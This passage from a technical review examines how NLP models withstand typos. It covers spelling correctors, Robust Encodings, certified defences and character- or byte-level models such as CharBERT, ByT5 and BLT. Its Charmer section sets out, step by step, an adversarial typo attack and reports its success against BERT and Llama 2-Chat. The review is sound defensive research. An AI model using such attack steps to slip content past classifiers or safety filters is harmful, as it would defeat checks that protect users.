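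The kind of typo used in training mattered even more than the choice of network. Jayanthi and colleagues' recognizer corrected 64.2% of the learners' mistakes when trained on random typos, and 76.0% when trained on misspellings modelled on those that people make.

These correctors also changed some correct words to wrong ones. In the learners' essays, 6.8% of words were misspelled, so a program that changed nothing would leave 93.2% of words correct. The recognizer with ELMo reached 96.5%. In every 1,000 words, it corrected about 54 of the 68 misspellings but introduced errors in about 21 correct words.

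More accurate spelling correction improved robustness to attack only slightly. Jayanthi and colleagues repeated the film-review attack on the three LSTM classifiers from the 2019 experiment, using the recognizer with ELMo as the defence. Accuracy after one edit was between 0.1 points lower and 2.5 points higher than with the original recognizer using pass-through. They did not include the neutral fallback in this comparison. On the character-only classifier, accuracy after one edit had been 55.2% with the original recognizer using that fallback, compared with 51.5% for the ELMo version using pass-through.

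A corrector based on BERT can also inherit BERT's trouble with typos. The one in *NeuSpell* averages the vectors of a word's subword tokens before predicting the correction, so a misspelling that changes the split also changes the vector used for the prediction. BERT-Defense avoids some of this by comparing spellings first and using BERT only to assess which words fit the context. A larger language model would probably correct more accidental typos. But an attacker who can query it can still search for typos that it corrects wrongly, and a corrector with a high correction rate can still have high sensitivity.

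### Robust Encodings

Jones and colleagues took the idea of low sensitivity further. Their method, Robust Encodings, sorts 100,000 common words into clusters and replaces each word in a text with the most frequent word in its cluster, without trying to recover the intended word. If a word and all its permitted typos get the same replacement, none of those typos can change BERT's input.

Assigning a typo to a cluster is difficult when different words can share it. "Aet" could be "at" with an extra e or "abet" without its b, and "abot" could come from "about" or "abet". A shared typo goes to the cluster of the most frequent word that could have produced it. Any string that is neither a listed word nor a permitted typo of one becomes the placeholder BERT uses for hidden words.

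Putting all the words in one cluster would make BERT immune to typos, but BERT would then receive the same text every time. With a separate cluster for each word, BERT would keep all the information, but many typos would lead to the wrong word. Jones and colleagues therefore look for clusters that balance the two. Written as a cost to minimize, with the weights they used, their objective is

$$0.7\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)| \;+\; 0.3\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_w\rVert^2.$$

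Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different replacements for w and its typos. In the second sum, v_w is the one-hot vector for w, and μ_w is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over w's cluster. This sum is zero if every word has its own cluster, and it grows quickly when frequent words share one.

Suppose "at" occurs 100 times in 10,000 words, "about" 50 times and "abet" once (invented frequencies). "At" and "about" share no typos, and both are more frequent than "abet", so a typo of either word always maps back to that word. A typo of "abet" can map to any of the three words.

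| Clusters | First sum | Second sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| at; about; abet | 100 + 50 + 3 = 153 | 0 | 107.1 |
| at; about and abet | 100 + 50 + 2 = 152 | 2.0 | 107.0 |
| all three together | 100 + 50 + 1 = 151 | 68.2 | 126.2 |

Merging "abet" with "about" lowers the objective slightly, since BERT loses only a rare word. Adding "at" would keep BERT from telling two common words apart and provide very little more protection. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merge that lowers the objective most, and stops when no merge lowers it. Jones and colleagues also tested a simpler version that clusters all words connected by a chain of shared typos, which would put all three words together.

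### Computing robust accuracy exactly

If each word can have one edit to its inner letters, a film review in SST has about 10⁹⁷ variants on average, too many to search. For about two thirds of the reviews, encoding turns all the variants into a single text, and for most of the others it leaves only a few. A program can run BERT on each of these texts and find out for certain whether any permitted combination of typos changes the label. Jones and colleagues counted the attack as successful for the 0.009% of test examples that had more than 10,000 possible encoded texts.

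They tested the method on six tasks. They could compute robust accuracy only for their own encodings, so for the other systems they ran a beam search over a small sample of typos. The corrector here is the 2019 recognizer with the neutral fallback.

| System, average over six tasks | No typos | Beam search | Every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computable |
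| Corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
| Encodings, chained clusters | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Encodings, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The encodings' exact robust accuracy is 71.3%, 36 points above the corrector's accuracy under the beam search. The true gap is probably wider, because the search tried only a tiny part of the corrector's possible inputs and a more thorough search could lower the corrector's accuracy further. When both were tested with the beam search, the gap was 38 points.

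However, BERT with the balanced clusters lost 10 points on text without typos. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. A service that receives mostly clean text would therefore make more mistakes with the encodings than without them. The corrector also lowered clean accuracy in this experiment, by 8 points on average, much more than in the original test on film reviews.

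The loss was smaller when the attacker could only rearrange inner letters. Rearranging them doesn't change the first letter, the last letter or the count of each inner letter, so Jones and colleagues could cluster words by those three features alone. With these clusters, BERT scored 81.4% with or without an attack, while the same kind of attack reduced ordinary BERT to 15.7%.

### Charmer and the attacks the correctors did not allow for

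The tests of the word recognizer and of Robust Encodings kept the first and last letters of each word fixed, and the recognizer's tests also left very common words and words of fewer than four letters unchanged. Both papers based these limits on research suggesting that people can still read words with jumbled inner letters. But careless typists sometimes get the first letter wrong, and TextBugger had already split words by inserting spaces.

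Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested what happens without such limits. Their Charmer attack works in the following steps:

1. Treat every character, and every gap between characters, as a position. Put a space at each position in turn and record the classifier's loss.
2. Keep the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
3. At each of these positions, try a deletion and every character that occurs in the dataset. Keep the altered text with the highest loss.
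4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the altered text, up to a limit of 10 edits for film reviews.

Charmer repeats the first step after each edit, so it can account for how one typo changes the effect of the next, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words only once. Against undefended BERT, Charmer succeeded on every film review that BERT had labelled correctly, averaging 1.47 edits. A faster version that keeps one position instead of 20 succeeded 95.5% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, averaging 2.55 edits.

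Abad Rocamora and colleagues then placed each defence in front of BERT and removed the limits one at a time. The table shows Charmer's success rate on film reviews.

| Limit lifted | Word recognizer | Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Leave short words alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Keep the last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
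| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All of these | 100% | 100% |

With every limit in place, Robust Encodings protected the model as designed, but the word recognizer gave much weaker protection than expected from the one-edit test. Charmer, which could edit several words, succeeded on 70% of the reviews, compared with 97% against undefended BERT under the same limits.

Both defences fail when an attacker can change a word's outer letters. The recognizer gives the first and last letters their own lists, so changing one of them removes much of its information about the word. The clusters contain only typos that keep the original outer letters, so "redious" would not count as a typo of "tedious". Unless it counts as a typo of some other word, BERT receives the placeholder. Unusual inner characters have the same effect, and a space splits one word into two fragments. When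 Charmer could use all of these edits, it needed only 1.28 on average to defeat the recognizer, fewer than it needed for BERT without a defence.

Jones and colleagues could include more typos when they build the clusters, but more words would then share typos. If the first letter could change, "zad" could be a typo of "bad" or "sad", and many other short words also differ only in their first letter. The clusters would have to grow, and accuracy on clean text would probably fall further.

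Some of Charmer's successes without limits may be unfair, because edits to short words and outer letters can more easily change the right answer, for example by turning "bad" into "bag". Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may destroy a word's meaning, but argue that this is acceptable if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. They check this with the kind of similarity score TextBugger uses, but such a score can't guarantee that a person would still choose the original label. This objection applies less to the results for single limits. With short words still protected and only one edit per word, changing first letters alone defeated the recognizer in nearly every case.

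### A better result for adversarial training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded that training on typos was more promising than correcting them, although such training had barely helped BERT in 2019. They generated new one-edit attacks against the current model throughout training, and their training objective also penalized the model for giving different outputs for the clean and altered versions of a text.

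| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-edit attack | Success of word-replacement attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer's typos | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

When clean accuracy is taken into account, training with Charmer raised accuracy after one edit from about 33% to about 69%. That is a little below the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reported for their best recognizer, but Charmer could edit any character in the review, including the first letters that the 2019 attacker could not change. Training with Charmer also lowered accuracy on clean text by five points and did not help against replaced words. Training on word replacements did not help against typos either, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than twice as much.

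However, the test used the same attack that produced the training data, and a different search might find more typos that work.

### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted edit can change the classifier's label for a given text. The share of texts with both a correct label and such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper bound. Robust Encodings computes robust accuracy exactly by keeping the number of possible inputs small. Other methods bound how far an edit can move the classifier's scores.

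One common technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the input with a range wide enough to cover every permitted edit, then calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. If the correct label's score stays above all the others throughout, no permitted edit can change the model's prediction. Jones and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Huang and colleagues that used this technique to guarantee 74.9% accuracy on film reviews with up to three substituted characters.

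Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why the technique does not extend easily to other typos. It requires a fixed input length, which insertions and deletions change. Even with substitutions alone, a range that covers any character at any position covers every text of that length, so the proof always fails. Huang and colleagues avoided this by calculating the ranges at a later layer, but they had to run the first part of the network on every one-edit version of the input, which can take tens of thousands of runs.

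*CERT-ED* (2024) instead classifies many copies of a text, each with random parts deleted, and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has edited two parts and the program deletes each part with a probability of 90%, then 81% of the copies contain neither edit. Those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the attack can't overturn a large enough majority. *CERT-ED* proves that substitutions are the worst case, so a text certified against a given number of substitutions is also safe from the same number of insertions, deletions or mixed edits. Such guarantees hold only with high probability, because the program estimates the majority from a sample of copies.

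The method in the 2025 paper, LipsLev, gives a definite guarantee after running the classifier once. It starts from the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted label and that of another label. If a single edit can change this margin by at most G, the number of edits that the prediction is certain to survive is at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{margin}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

for the label where this number is smallest. With a margin of 2.6 and G equal to 1, for example, two edits can lower the margin to 0.6 at worst, so the prediction stays the same.

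Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G by calculating how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs and multiplying the results. They measure these differences by extending Levenshtein distance to sequences of vectors, which allows the sequences to have different lengths. A real edit is unlikely to have the worst possible effect in every layer, so the product tends to overestimate the edit's effect. They therefore also train the classifier so that G stays at 1.

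On AG's News, LipsLev certified that 38.80% of articles would be classified correctly after any single character edit, and 13.93% after any two. The edits could affect any character, including spaces and the first and last letters of words. True robust accuracy may be higher, since some uncertified articles may also be robust. Certification took about a ten-thousandth of the time earlier methods needed.

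The guarantee applies to convolutional networks that take characters as input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues expect that they can extend the method to more complex models, but BERT would pose an additional problem because LipsLev relies on one edit changing one character of the input, and a single edit can replace several of BERT's tokens. Jones and colleagues write that the bounds from earlier certified training methods also become looser as networks get deeper, and for a model like BERT they are too loose to prove anything.

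## Pretrained models that read characters or bytes, from 2020

A spelling corrector leaves the tokenizer in place, so the tokenizer can still split a word into the wrong pieces if the corrector misses a typo. From 2020, several groups instead built models that read characters or bytes, either alongside subword tokens or in place of them, so that a misspelled word gives the model mostly the same input as the correct spelling.

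The character-level classifiers of 2017 to 2019 had the same advantage, but they were among the most fragile models of their time. Unlike them, the newer models are pretrained on a large corpus before fine-tuning. They usually lose a few points less to random typos than comparable subword models do. There is much less evidence on adversarial typos.

### CharBERT: characters beside subwords

A subword tokenizer splits "backhand" into "back" and "hand". The misspelling "bachand" is missing only the k, but it is split into "b", "ach" and "and". Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) use this example in *CharBERT* to show how fragile subword tokens are. When they removed a random character from the nouns in a set of news texts, about 78% of the nouns got completely different tokens.

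CharBERT keeps BERT's tokens and adds a second channel for characters:

1. A recurrent network processes all the characters of the input in both directions and produces a vector for each.
2. For each subword token, CharBERT joins the vectors of the token's first and last characters. Every token then has two vectors, one from the vocabulary table and one from its characters.
3. Both vectors pass through BERT's layers. After each layer, a small module mixes the two and adds part of the mixture back to each, so the channels exchange information but stay separate.

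The token channel starts from BERT's existing weights and continues BERT's pretraining task of predicting hidden tokens. For the character channel, a program misspells 15% of the words by dropping, adding or swapping inner letters, and the channel has to predict each intended word from a list of 30,000. CharBERT therefore learns something like the word recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues inside the model. The tokenizer still decides where tokens begin and end, so a typo can still change the number of tokens.

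### CharacterBERT: one vector per word

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, removed subwords. They were working on medical text, where BERT's general vocabulary splits "paracetamol" into para, ce, tam, ol. Their model splits text only into words and punctuation marks, then builds each word's vector with a module from ELMo.

The module gives every character a vector of 16 numbers and slides 2,048 filters along the word, each covering between one and seven characters. It keeps the strongest response of each filter, and further layers reduce these responses to 768 numbers, the size of a BERT token vector. The rest of the model is the same as in BERT. Since each word gets exactly one vector, a typo can't change the length of the sequence unless it adds or removes a space or a punctuation mark.

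Pretraining also uses BERT's tasks, except that the model predicts whole hidden words instead of word pieces. It chooses from the 100,000 most frequent words in the training text.

### CANINE and ByT5: no subwords in the input

CANINE (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) takes the Unicode number of each character as input and doesn't need the text to be split into words first. A table with a row for every possible character would be very large, so CANINE uses eight smaller tables of 16,000 rows each. Eight fixed formulas, one per table, use the character's number to pick a row, and the model joins the eight rows into one vector. Two characters may share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share rows in all eight.

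CANINE's first layer adds information from neighbouring characters to each character's vector. The model then merges every four positions into one, which reduces 2,048 characters to 512 positions, and passes these through a 12-layer network like BERT's. In pretraining, it predicts hidden stretches of text. There are two versions: CANINE-C predicts the missing characters one at a time in random order, while CANINE-S predicts the missing subword tokens and needs a tokenizer only for this pretraining task.

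Merging characters in groups of four may cause a problem similar to segmentation damage. A missing letter moves every later character one place to the left, so the groups contain different letters from that point on. The first layer may soften this effect, because it has already spread information between neighbouring characters.

ByT5 has the simplest input of these models. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) started from mT5, a multilingual model that uses subwords and produces its answers as text. They replaced its vocabulary with the 256 possible bytes and fed these directly into a standard network. In pretraining, mT5 fills in missing stretches of about three tokens, and ByT5 fills in about 20 bytes at a time. They also made the part that processes the input three times as deep as the part that produces the output. They suspect that these layers have to replace the missing vocabulary table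 by learning which strings of bytes form which words.

The table shows what each design receives when the k is missing from "backhand".

| Model | Input for "backhand" | Input for "bachand" |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords only | back, hand | b, ach, and |
| CharBERT | back, hand, plus 8 characters | b, ach, and, plus 7 characters |
| CharacterBERT | one vector built from 8 characters | one vector built from 7 characters |
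| CANINE | 8 characters, later merged by fours | 7 characters, later merged by fours |
| ByT5 | 8 bytes | 7 bytes |

None of these designs encodes what characters look like. Replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а changes the code point that CANINE reads and the bytes that ByT5 reads, but leaves the word's other letters unchanged.

### What the longer sequences cost

In mT5's training data, a subword token holds 4.1 bytes on average, so a byte-level model needs about four times as many positions for the same text. Most layers do a fixed amount of computation per position, so their computation also rises about fourfold. Attention compares every position with every other, so it requires about 17 times as much computation.

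The four designs deal with this in different ways.

| Model | Positions in the main network | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CharBERT | As many as BERT | 5 million extra parameters on top of 110 million |
| CharacterBERT | One per word | 55 hours of pretraining, against 26.5 for BERT |
| CANINE | One per four characters | 6,050 to 6,400 pretraining examples per second, against 9,000 for multilingual BERT |
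| ByT5 | One per byte | Up to 9.5 times slower than mT5 in use |

CharacterBERT uses shorter sequences than BERT and runs slightly faster once trained, but it is slow to pretrain, mainly because it must choose among 100,000 words. CANINE gets most of its speed from its merging step. When Clark and colleagues only replaced subwords with characters in a BERT-type model, it processed just 925 examples per second and answered questions less accurately than the subword model.

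ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 at judging pairs of sentences, but about as fast at converting single words into their pronunciation. Xue and colleagues put the additional pretraining time at 33%. But ByT5 trained on sequences of 1,024 bytes, which hold only about a quarter as much text as the 1,024 subword tokens in mT5's sequences. By this reckoning, pretraining ByT5 on as much text as mT5 would take about five times as long.

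### CharBERT against the other defences

Ma and colleagues compared CharBERT with ordinary BERT, with BERT reading input corrected by the recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues (using the pass-through fallback), and with a model they called AdvBERT, which was BERT after adversarial pretraining on the same data and for the same number of steps as CharBERT. AdvBERT is unrelated to the Adv-BERT paper by Sun and colleagues.

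The paper misspelled every word of four or more letters by deleting, adding, swapping or replacing a letter at random. This altered about half of all words in two of the tasks. In SQuAD 2.0 it altered only the questions, which amounted to 23% of the words. The paper calls these changes attacks, but the typos were random, and no search selected the harmful ones.

| Model | QNLI, clean | QNLI, typos | Names, clean | Names, typos | SQuAD 2.0, clean | SQuAD 2.0, typos |
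|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 63.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 50.1 |
| AdvBERT | 90.8 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Recognizer and BERT | 84.0 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 67.8 | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| CharBERT | 91.7 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 56.3 |

(QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and "Names" means finding names in news text.)

CharBERT had the highest score in every column, but its lead on SQuAD 2.0 is less meaningful than it seems. About half of the questions in that dataset have no answer, so a model that always declined to answer would score about 50. With typos, BERT did no better than that, and CharBERT did only six points better.

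The recognizer performed much worse on clean text here than in its original tests. Pruthi and colleagues had trained it on film reviews, but here it had to recognize words from encyclopedia articles and news. A recognizer trained on such text might have come closer to CharBERT's performance.

CharBERT differs from BERT in both its input and its training. Ma and colleagues also tested a version without the misspelling task, so the effects of the two changes can be estimated separately. They measured accuracy on QNLI with typos.

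| Input | No training on typos | Training on typos |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 63.4 (BERT) | 75.8 (AdvBERT) |
| Subwords and characters | 68.3 | 80.1 (CharBERT) |

Adding characters raised accuracy by four to five points and training on typos raised it by about 12, whether or not the two were combined. Some of BERT's disadvantage may come from having had less pretraining than the other three models. Three of the four kinds of typo in the test also occurred in CharBERT's training, and its advantage might be smaller with unfamiliar kinds.

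El Boukkouri and colleagues found a similar benefit from characters alone. They pretrained a medical BERT and a medical CharacterBERT under the same conditions, without adding typos, then tested both on pairs of sentences from clinical notes. CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead on clean text and about five points ahead when they misspelled 40% of the words in the test set. Both models became more robust when the fine-tuning data also contained typos, and CharacterBERT was still ahead.

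One might expect a robust model to give a misspelled word nearly the same vector as the correct word. Ma and colleagues found otherwise. They compared the final vectors of words with and without typos, and the published values imply an average cosine similarity of 0.88 for BERT, 0.92 for AdvBERT and 0.80 for CharBERT. CharBERT's vectors thus changed the most, although its answers were the most robust. The paper suggests that the misspelling task leads CharBERT to represent misspelled words in a different way, which the layers above can then use. (Ma and colleagues call their measure sensitivity, but it is not the count of distinct inputs that Pruthi and colleagues introduced under that name.)

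### ByT5 and mT5 on noisy text

Xue and colleagues changed text in five ways and measured how many points each model lost. For XNLI, the models were fine-tuned only on English, then judged in many languages whether one sentence follows from another. For TyDiQA, they answered questions about a passage, also in several languages. "Trained" means that the fine-tuning data contained the same kind of change as the test data.

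| Change | XNLI, untrained: mT5 | ByT5 | XNLI, trained: mT5 | ByT5 | TyDiQA, trained: mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters missing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Capitals with spaces, "A N O W L" | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 | 27.7 | 4.8 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 0.2 |

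ByT5's scores fell less than mT5's in every comparison. Its advantage was greatest with random capitals and with capitals separated by spaces, neither of which is a typo in the usual sense. Capitalizing letters can completely change a word's subword tokens, whereas a byte-level model only has to learn that 26 bytes have another form. Uncased BERT avoids the problem more simply by lower-casing the text first.

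For missing characters, which resemble ordinary typos more closely, ByT5's advantage over mT5 was 2.0 to 6.9 points. Fine-tuning on text with missing characters reduced mT5's drop on XNLI from 18.3 to 10.2 points, slightly less than ByT5's 11.4-point drop without such training. As with CharBERT, training on typos helped at least as much as changing the input.

The two models had the same number of parameters but were not otherwise evenly matched. ByT5 was at a disadvantage because it was pretrained on about a quarter as much text, but it also used more computation on each sentence, which probably helped it. The models also divided their layers differently between processing input and producing output.

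The noise results cover only the Large size. For clean English text, Xue and colleagues published scores at all five sizes on two collections of language tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

| Size | Parameters | Share in mT5's vocabulary | GLUE: mT5 | GLUE: ByT5 | SuperGLUE: mT5 | SuperGLUE: ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million | 85% | 75.6 | 80.5 | 60.2 | 67.8 |
| Base | 582 million | 66% | 83.0 | 85.3 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
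| Large | 1.23 billion | 42% | 87.6 | 87.0 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| XL | 3.74 billion | 27% | 88.7 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| XXL | 12.9 billion | 16% | 90.7 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 |

ByT5 did better than mT5 at the two smallest sizes and slightly worse at the other three. Vocabulary size may explain this pattern. The multilingual vocabulary takes up most of a small mT5's parameters (third column), but any one sentence uses only a few of its entries. ByT5 has almost no vocabulary table, so it can use those parameters in every calculation. This advantage shrinks as the models grow.

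ByT5's lead over mT5 in answering questions about tweets fell from 11.3 points at the smallest model size to 1.2 at the largest. This is some indirect evidence about how size affects the handling of messy text. But the tweets' spelling may not be the reason for the lead, since ByT5 also led at every size on two other tasks in which the model writes its answer. ByT5 kept more of its lead at larger sizes in tasks that depend directly on letters. In predicting how words are pronounced, the largest mT5 got 40.1% of words wrong and the largest ByT5 got 13.8%.

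### Why the older character models did so badly

Pretraining partly explains why these results differ from those of earlier character-level classifiers, which attacks fooled easily. The character-only classifier of Pruthi and colleagues made many mistakes even on unedited reviews, so it had not learned English spelling or sentence structure well. CharacterBERT builds its word vectors with filters much like those in the news classifier that HotFlip attacked. Half of them cover seven characters at a time, so a typo in a short word probably changes most of the filters' outputs too. But CharacterBERT has 12 further layers, pretrained on more than 3 billion tokens, which can use the surrounding words to infer what a damaged word means.

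The choice of typos probably matters more. HotFlip and Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits, while the tests of CharBERT, CharacterBERT and ByT5 used random ones. Older character-based models, such as ELMo and the toxicity classifier of Gil and colleagues, had also withstood random changes fairly well.

Pretraining doesn't reduce the number of distinct inputs an attacker can try, since almost every edit still gives ByT5 a new sequence of bytes. A model that handles a typical edit well may therefore fail on the worst one.

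Byte input may even make it easier for an attacker with white-box access to search for adversarial edits. Unlike BERT, ByT5 gives every byte its own input position, so HotFlip's use of gradients to choose character edits could work again. The same property could help defenders extend methods such as LipsLev, whose guarantee so far covers only convolutional networks.

Xue and colleagues mention adversarial misspellings as a reason to test ByT5 on unfamiliar noise, but they did not search for changes that would harm a model's performance. Their results therefore don't show how ByT5 would compare with mT5 under such a search.

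### The Byte Latent Transformer

In 2024, large language models still used subwords, mostly because the longer sequences of characters or bytes take more computation. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) built with researchers at Meta, reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. The large network in the middle of the model runs once per patch instead of once per byte.

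A small language model chooses the patches. At each position i it calculates the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next byte is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

Here v runs over the 256 possible bytes, and p is the probability of each one given all the bytes before it. The basic version starts a new patch wherever the entropy exceeds a set threshold. Another version starts a new patch wherever the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next.

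Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the text so far ends in "hopele". If the small model gives the letter s a probability of 98% and one other letter 2%, the entropy is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms), and the s joins the current patch. At the start of the next word, four letters might be equally likely, which raises the entropy to about 1.4 and starts a new patch. BLT therefore uses less computation on the predictable endings of words than on their beginnings.

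A small network, the local encoder, turns the bytes of each patch into vectors for the large network. It also uses vectors for the groups of three to eight bytes that end at each position, which help it recognize familiar strings. Another small network, the local decoder, converts the large network's output back into bytes.

A typo can probably change BLT's patches too, since the letters after a misspelling are harder to predict and may start new patches. But BLT computes a patch's vectors from its bytes, so the model still has the spelling, which a token's index doesn't provide. Pagnoni and colleagues preferred setting patch boundaries by predictability to using patches of a fixed size, partly because fixed-size patches can split the same word differently in different places.

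The BLT researchers trained a BLT with 8 billion parameters and a comparison model with the subword tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's language model. Both used the same data and amount of computation in training, so this comparison is much fairer than the one between ByT5 and mT5. On seven standard tasks, BLT averaged 61.1% and the subword model 60.0%. But after training, the researchers lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1. This created more patches, which improved BLT's results but also increased the computation it used during the tests.

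The noise test used HellaSwag, a task in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short text. The table also includes Llama 3.1, a subword model of the same size that Meta trained on about 16 times as much data.

| Change | Subword model | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Missing characters | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
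| Capitals with spaces | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |

BLT did better than the matched subword model with every kind of change. With missing characters it was 4.4 points ahead, but it was already 1.5 points ahead on clean text. The difference, 2.9 points, is near the lower end of ByT5's advantage over mT5. BLT still lost more than 22 points when characters were missing.

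Llama 3.1 came close to BLT without any change to its input. The paper reports an average of 64.3 on the noisy texts for both models, though BLT's five scores average 65.1. Training on 16 times as much data can therefore make up for most of the disadvantage of subwords on this test.

More data did not have the same effect on tasks about letters. On the CUTE benchmark, Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT scored 54.1% overall, the matched subword model 27.5% and Llama 3.1 20.0%. Scores varied widely across the individual tasks.

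| Task | Subword model | BLT |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out a word | 1.1 | 99.9 |
| Say whether a word contains a given letter | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| Replace a letter | 0.4 | 48.7 |
| Swap two letters | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Delete a letter | 34.6 | 35.9 |
| Insert a letter | 7.5 | 7.6 |

BLT could spell almost every word, but it was hardly better than the subword model at deleting or inserting a letter. The score of 0.0 in the second row is lower than guessing "yes" or "no" would give, which suggests that the subword model didn't answer in the required form. Some of the other differences may have the same cause. Spelling well is also different from being robust to typos. BLT led by almost 99 points in spelling but by less than five on text with missing characters.

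### Byte-level models of 2025 and 2026, and why subwords remain common

H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network, whereas BLT needs a separate model to place them. Like BLT, it has an encoder that compresses the input, a main network that does most of the computation, and a decoder that restores the original length. Since training adjusts the boundaries to improve the model's predictions, H-Net could in principle learn useful groupings for misspelled words.

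*Bolmo* (2025) converts an existing subword model into a byte-level one, which takes less computation than training one from scratch. The paper claims that its models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, match or surpass the best subword models of their size and run almost as fast. Because Bolmo inherits what the subword model had learned, this result does not show that a byte-level model trained from scratch with the same data and computation would do equally well. General scores on clean text also don't measure robustness to typos.

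Letter-based tasks are still a common way to test such models. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) scores them on spelling and on inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping characters, alongside general tests of language and reasoning. The goal of these letter-based tasks is to manipulate letters, so they complement tests on misspelled text but can't replace them.

Byte-level models' parity with subword models was still disputed in April 2026, after both BLT and Bolmo had claimed it. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and in results on downstream tasks. The paper acknowledges that subword models have trouble with spelling and with rarely trained tokens. Its experiments imitate individual effects of subword tokenization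 in a byte-level model to find out which ones make training more efficient.

Subwords also make it easier to memorize names. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, CANINE-C scored 74.0 at finding names in news text from four European languages, compared with 87.8 for their subword model trained on the same data. CANINE-C missed "JCPenney" and recognized only the first word of "TAMPA BAY". Adding vectors for short groups of characters raised its score to 86.7 but made it somewhat slower.

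Altıntaş and colleagues observed, however, that tokenizers which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those with smaller pieces. The tokenizer of multilingual BERT, for example, has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into doc and ##tro. Larger pieces shorten the sequence and reduce computation, but they also let a single typo change more of the sequence. For a developer whose users mostly type correctly, the saving in computation can easily outweigh a few points of accuracy on misspelled text, particularly since training a subword model on typos recovers at least as many points as switching to characters did in the CharBERT experiment.

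## Whether larger models cope better with typos, 2020 to 2026

Within one family of models, the larger versions usually keep a greater share of their accuracy when a text contains random typos. The advantage is often modest, though, and two models of about the same size can differ more than a small model and a large one. The comparisons here all concern models that use subword tokens. (The noise tests of ByT5 and mT5 covered only one size.)

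### Scrambled words and hidden spellings, 2020 to 2022

An early comparison across sizes used scrambled words instead of typos. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on restoring words with rearranged letters or with symbols inserted between the letters. The larger versions did better. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest removed the inserted symbols correctly in about two thirds of cases, but it solved only about 15% of the anagrams that kept just the first and last letters in place. It could hardly ever restore a word spelled backwards.

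A model needs to know something about the letters inside its tokens to cope with typos. Two studies from 2022 looked for this knowledge in the token vectors. Itzhak and Levy trained a separate network to spell out tokens from RoBERTa's vectors, and it spelled up to a third of the vocabulary exactly right. Kaushal and Mahowald trained classifiers to detect whether a token contains a given letter, and these generally worked better on the vectors of larger models.

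AdvGLUE (2021), a collection of altered texts for testing language understanding, mixes adversarial typos with replaced words and rewritten sentences, so a model's overall score doesn't measure its robustness to typos alone.

### Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo

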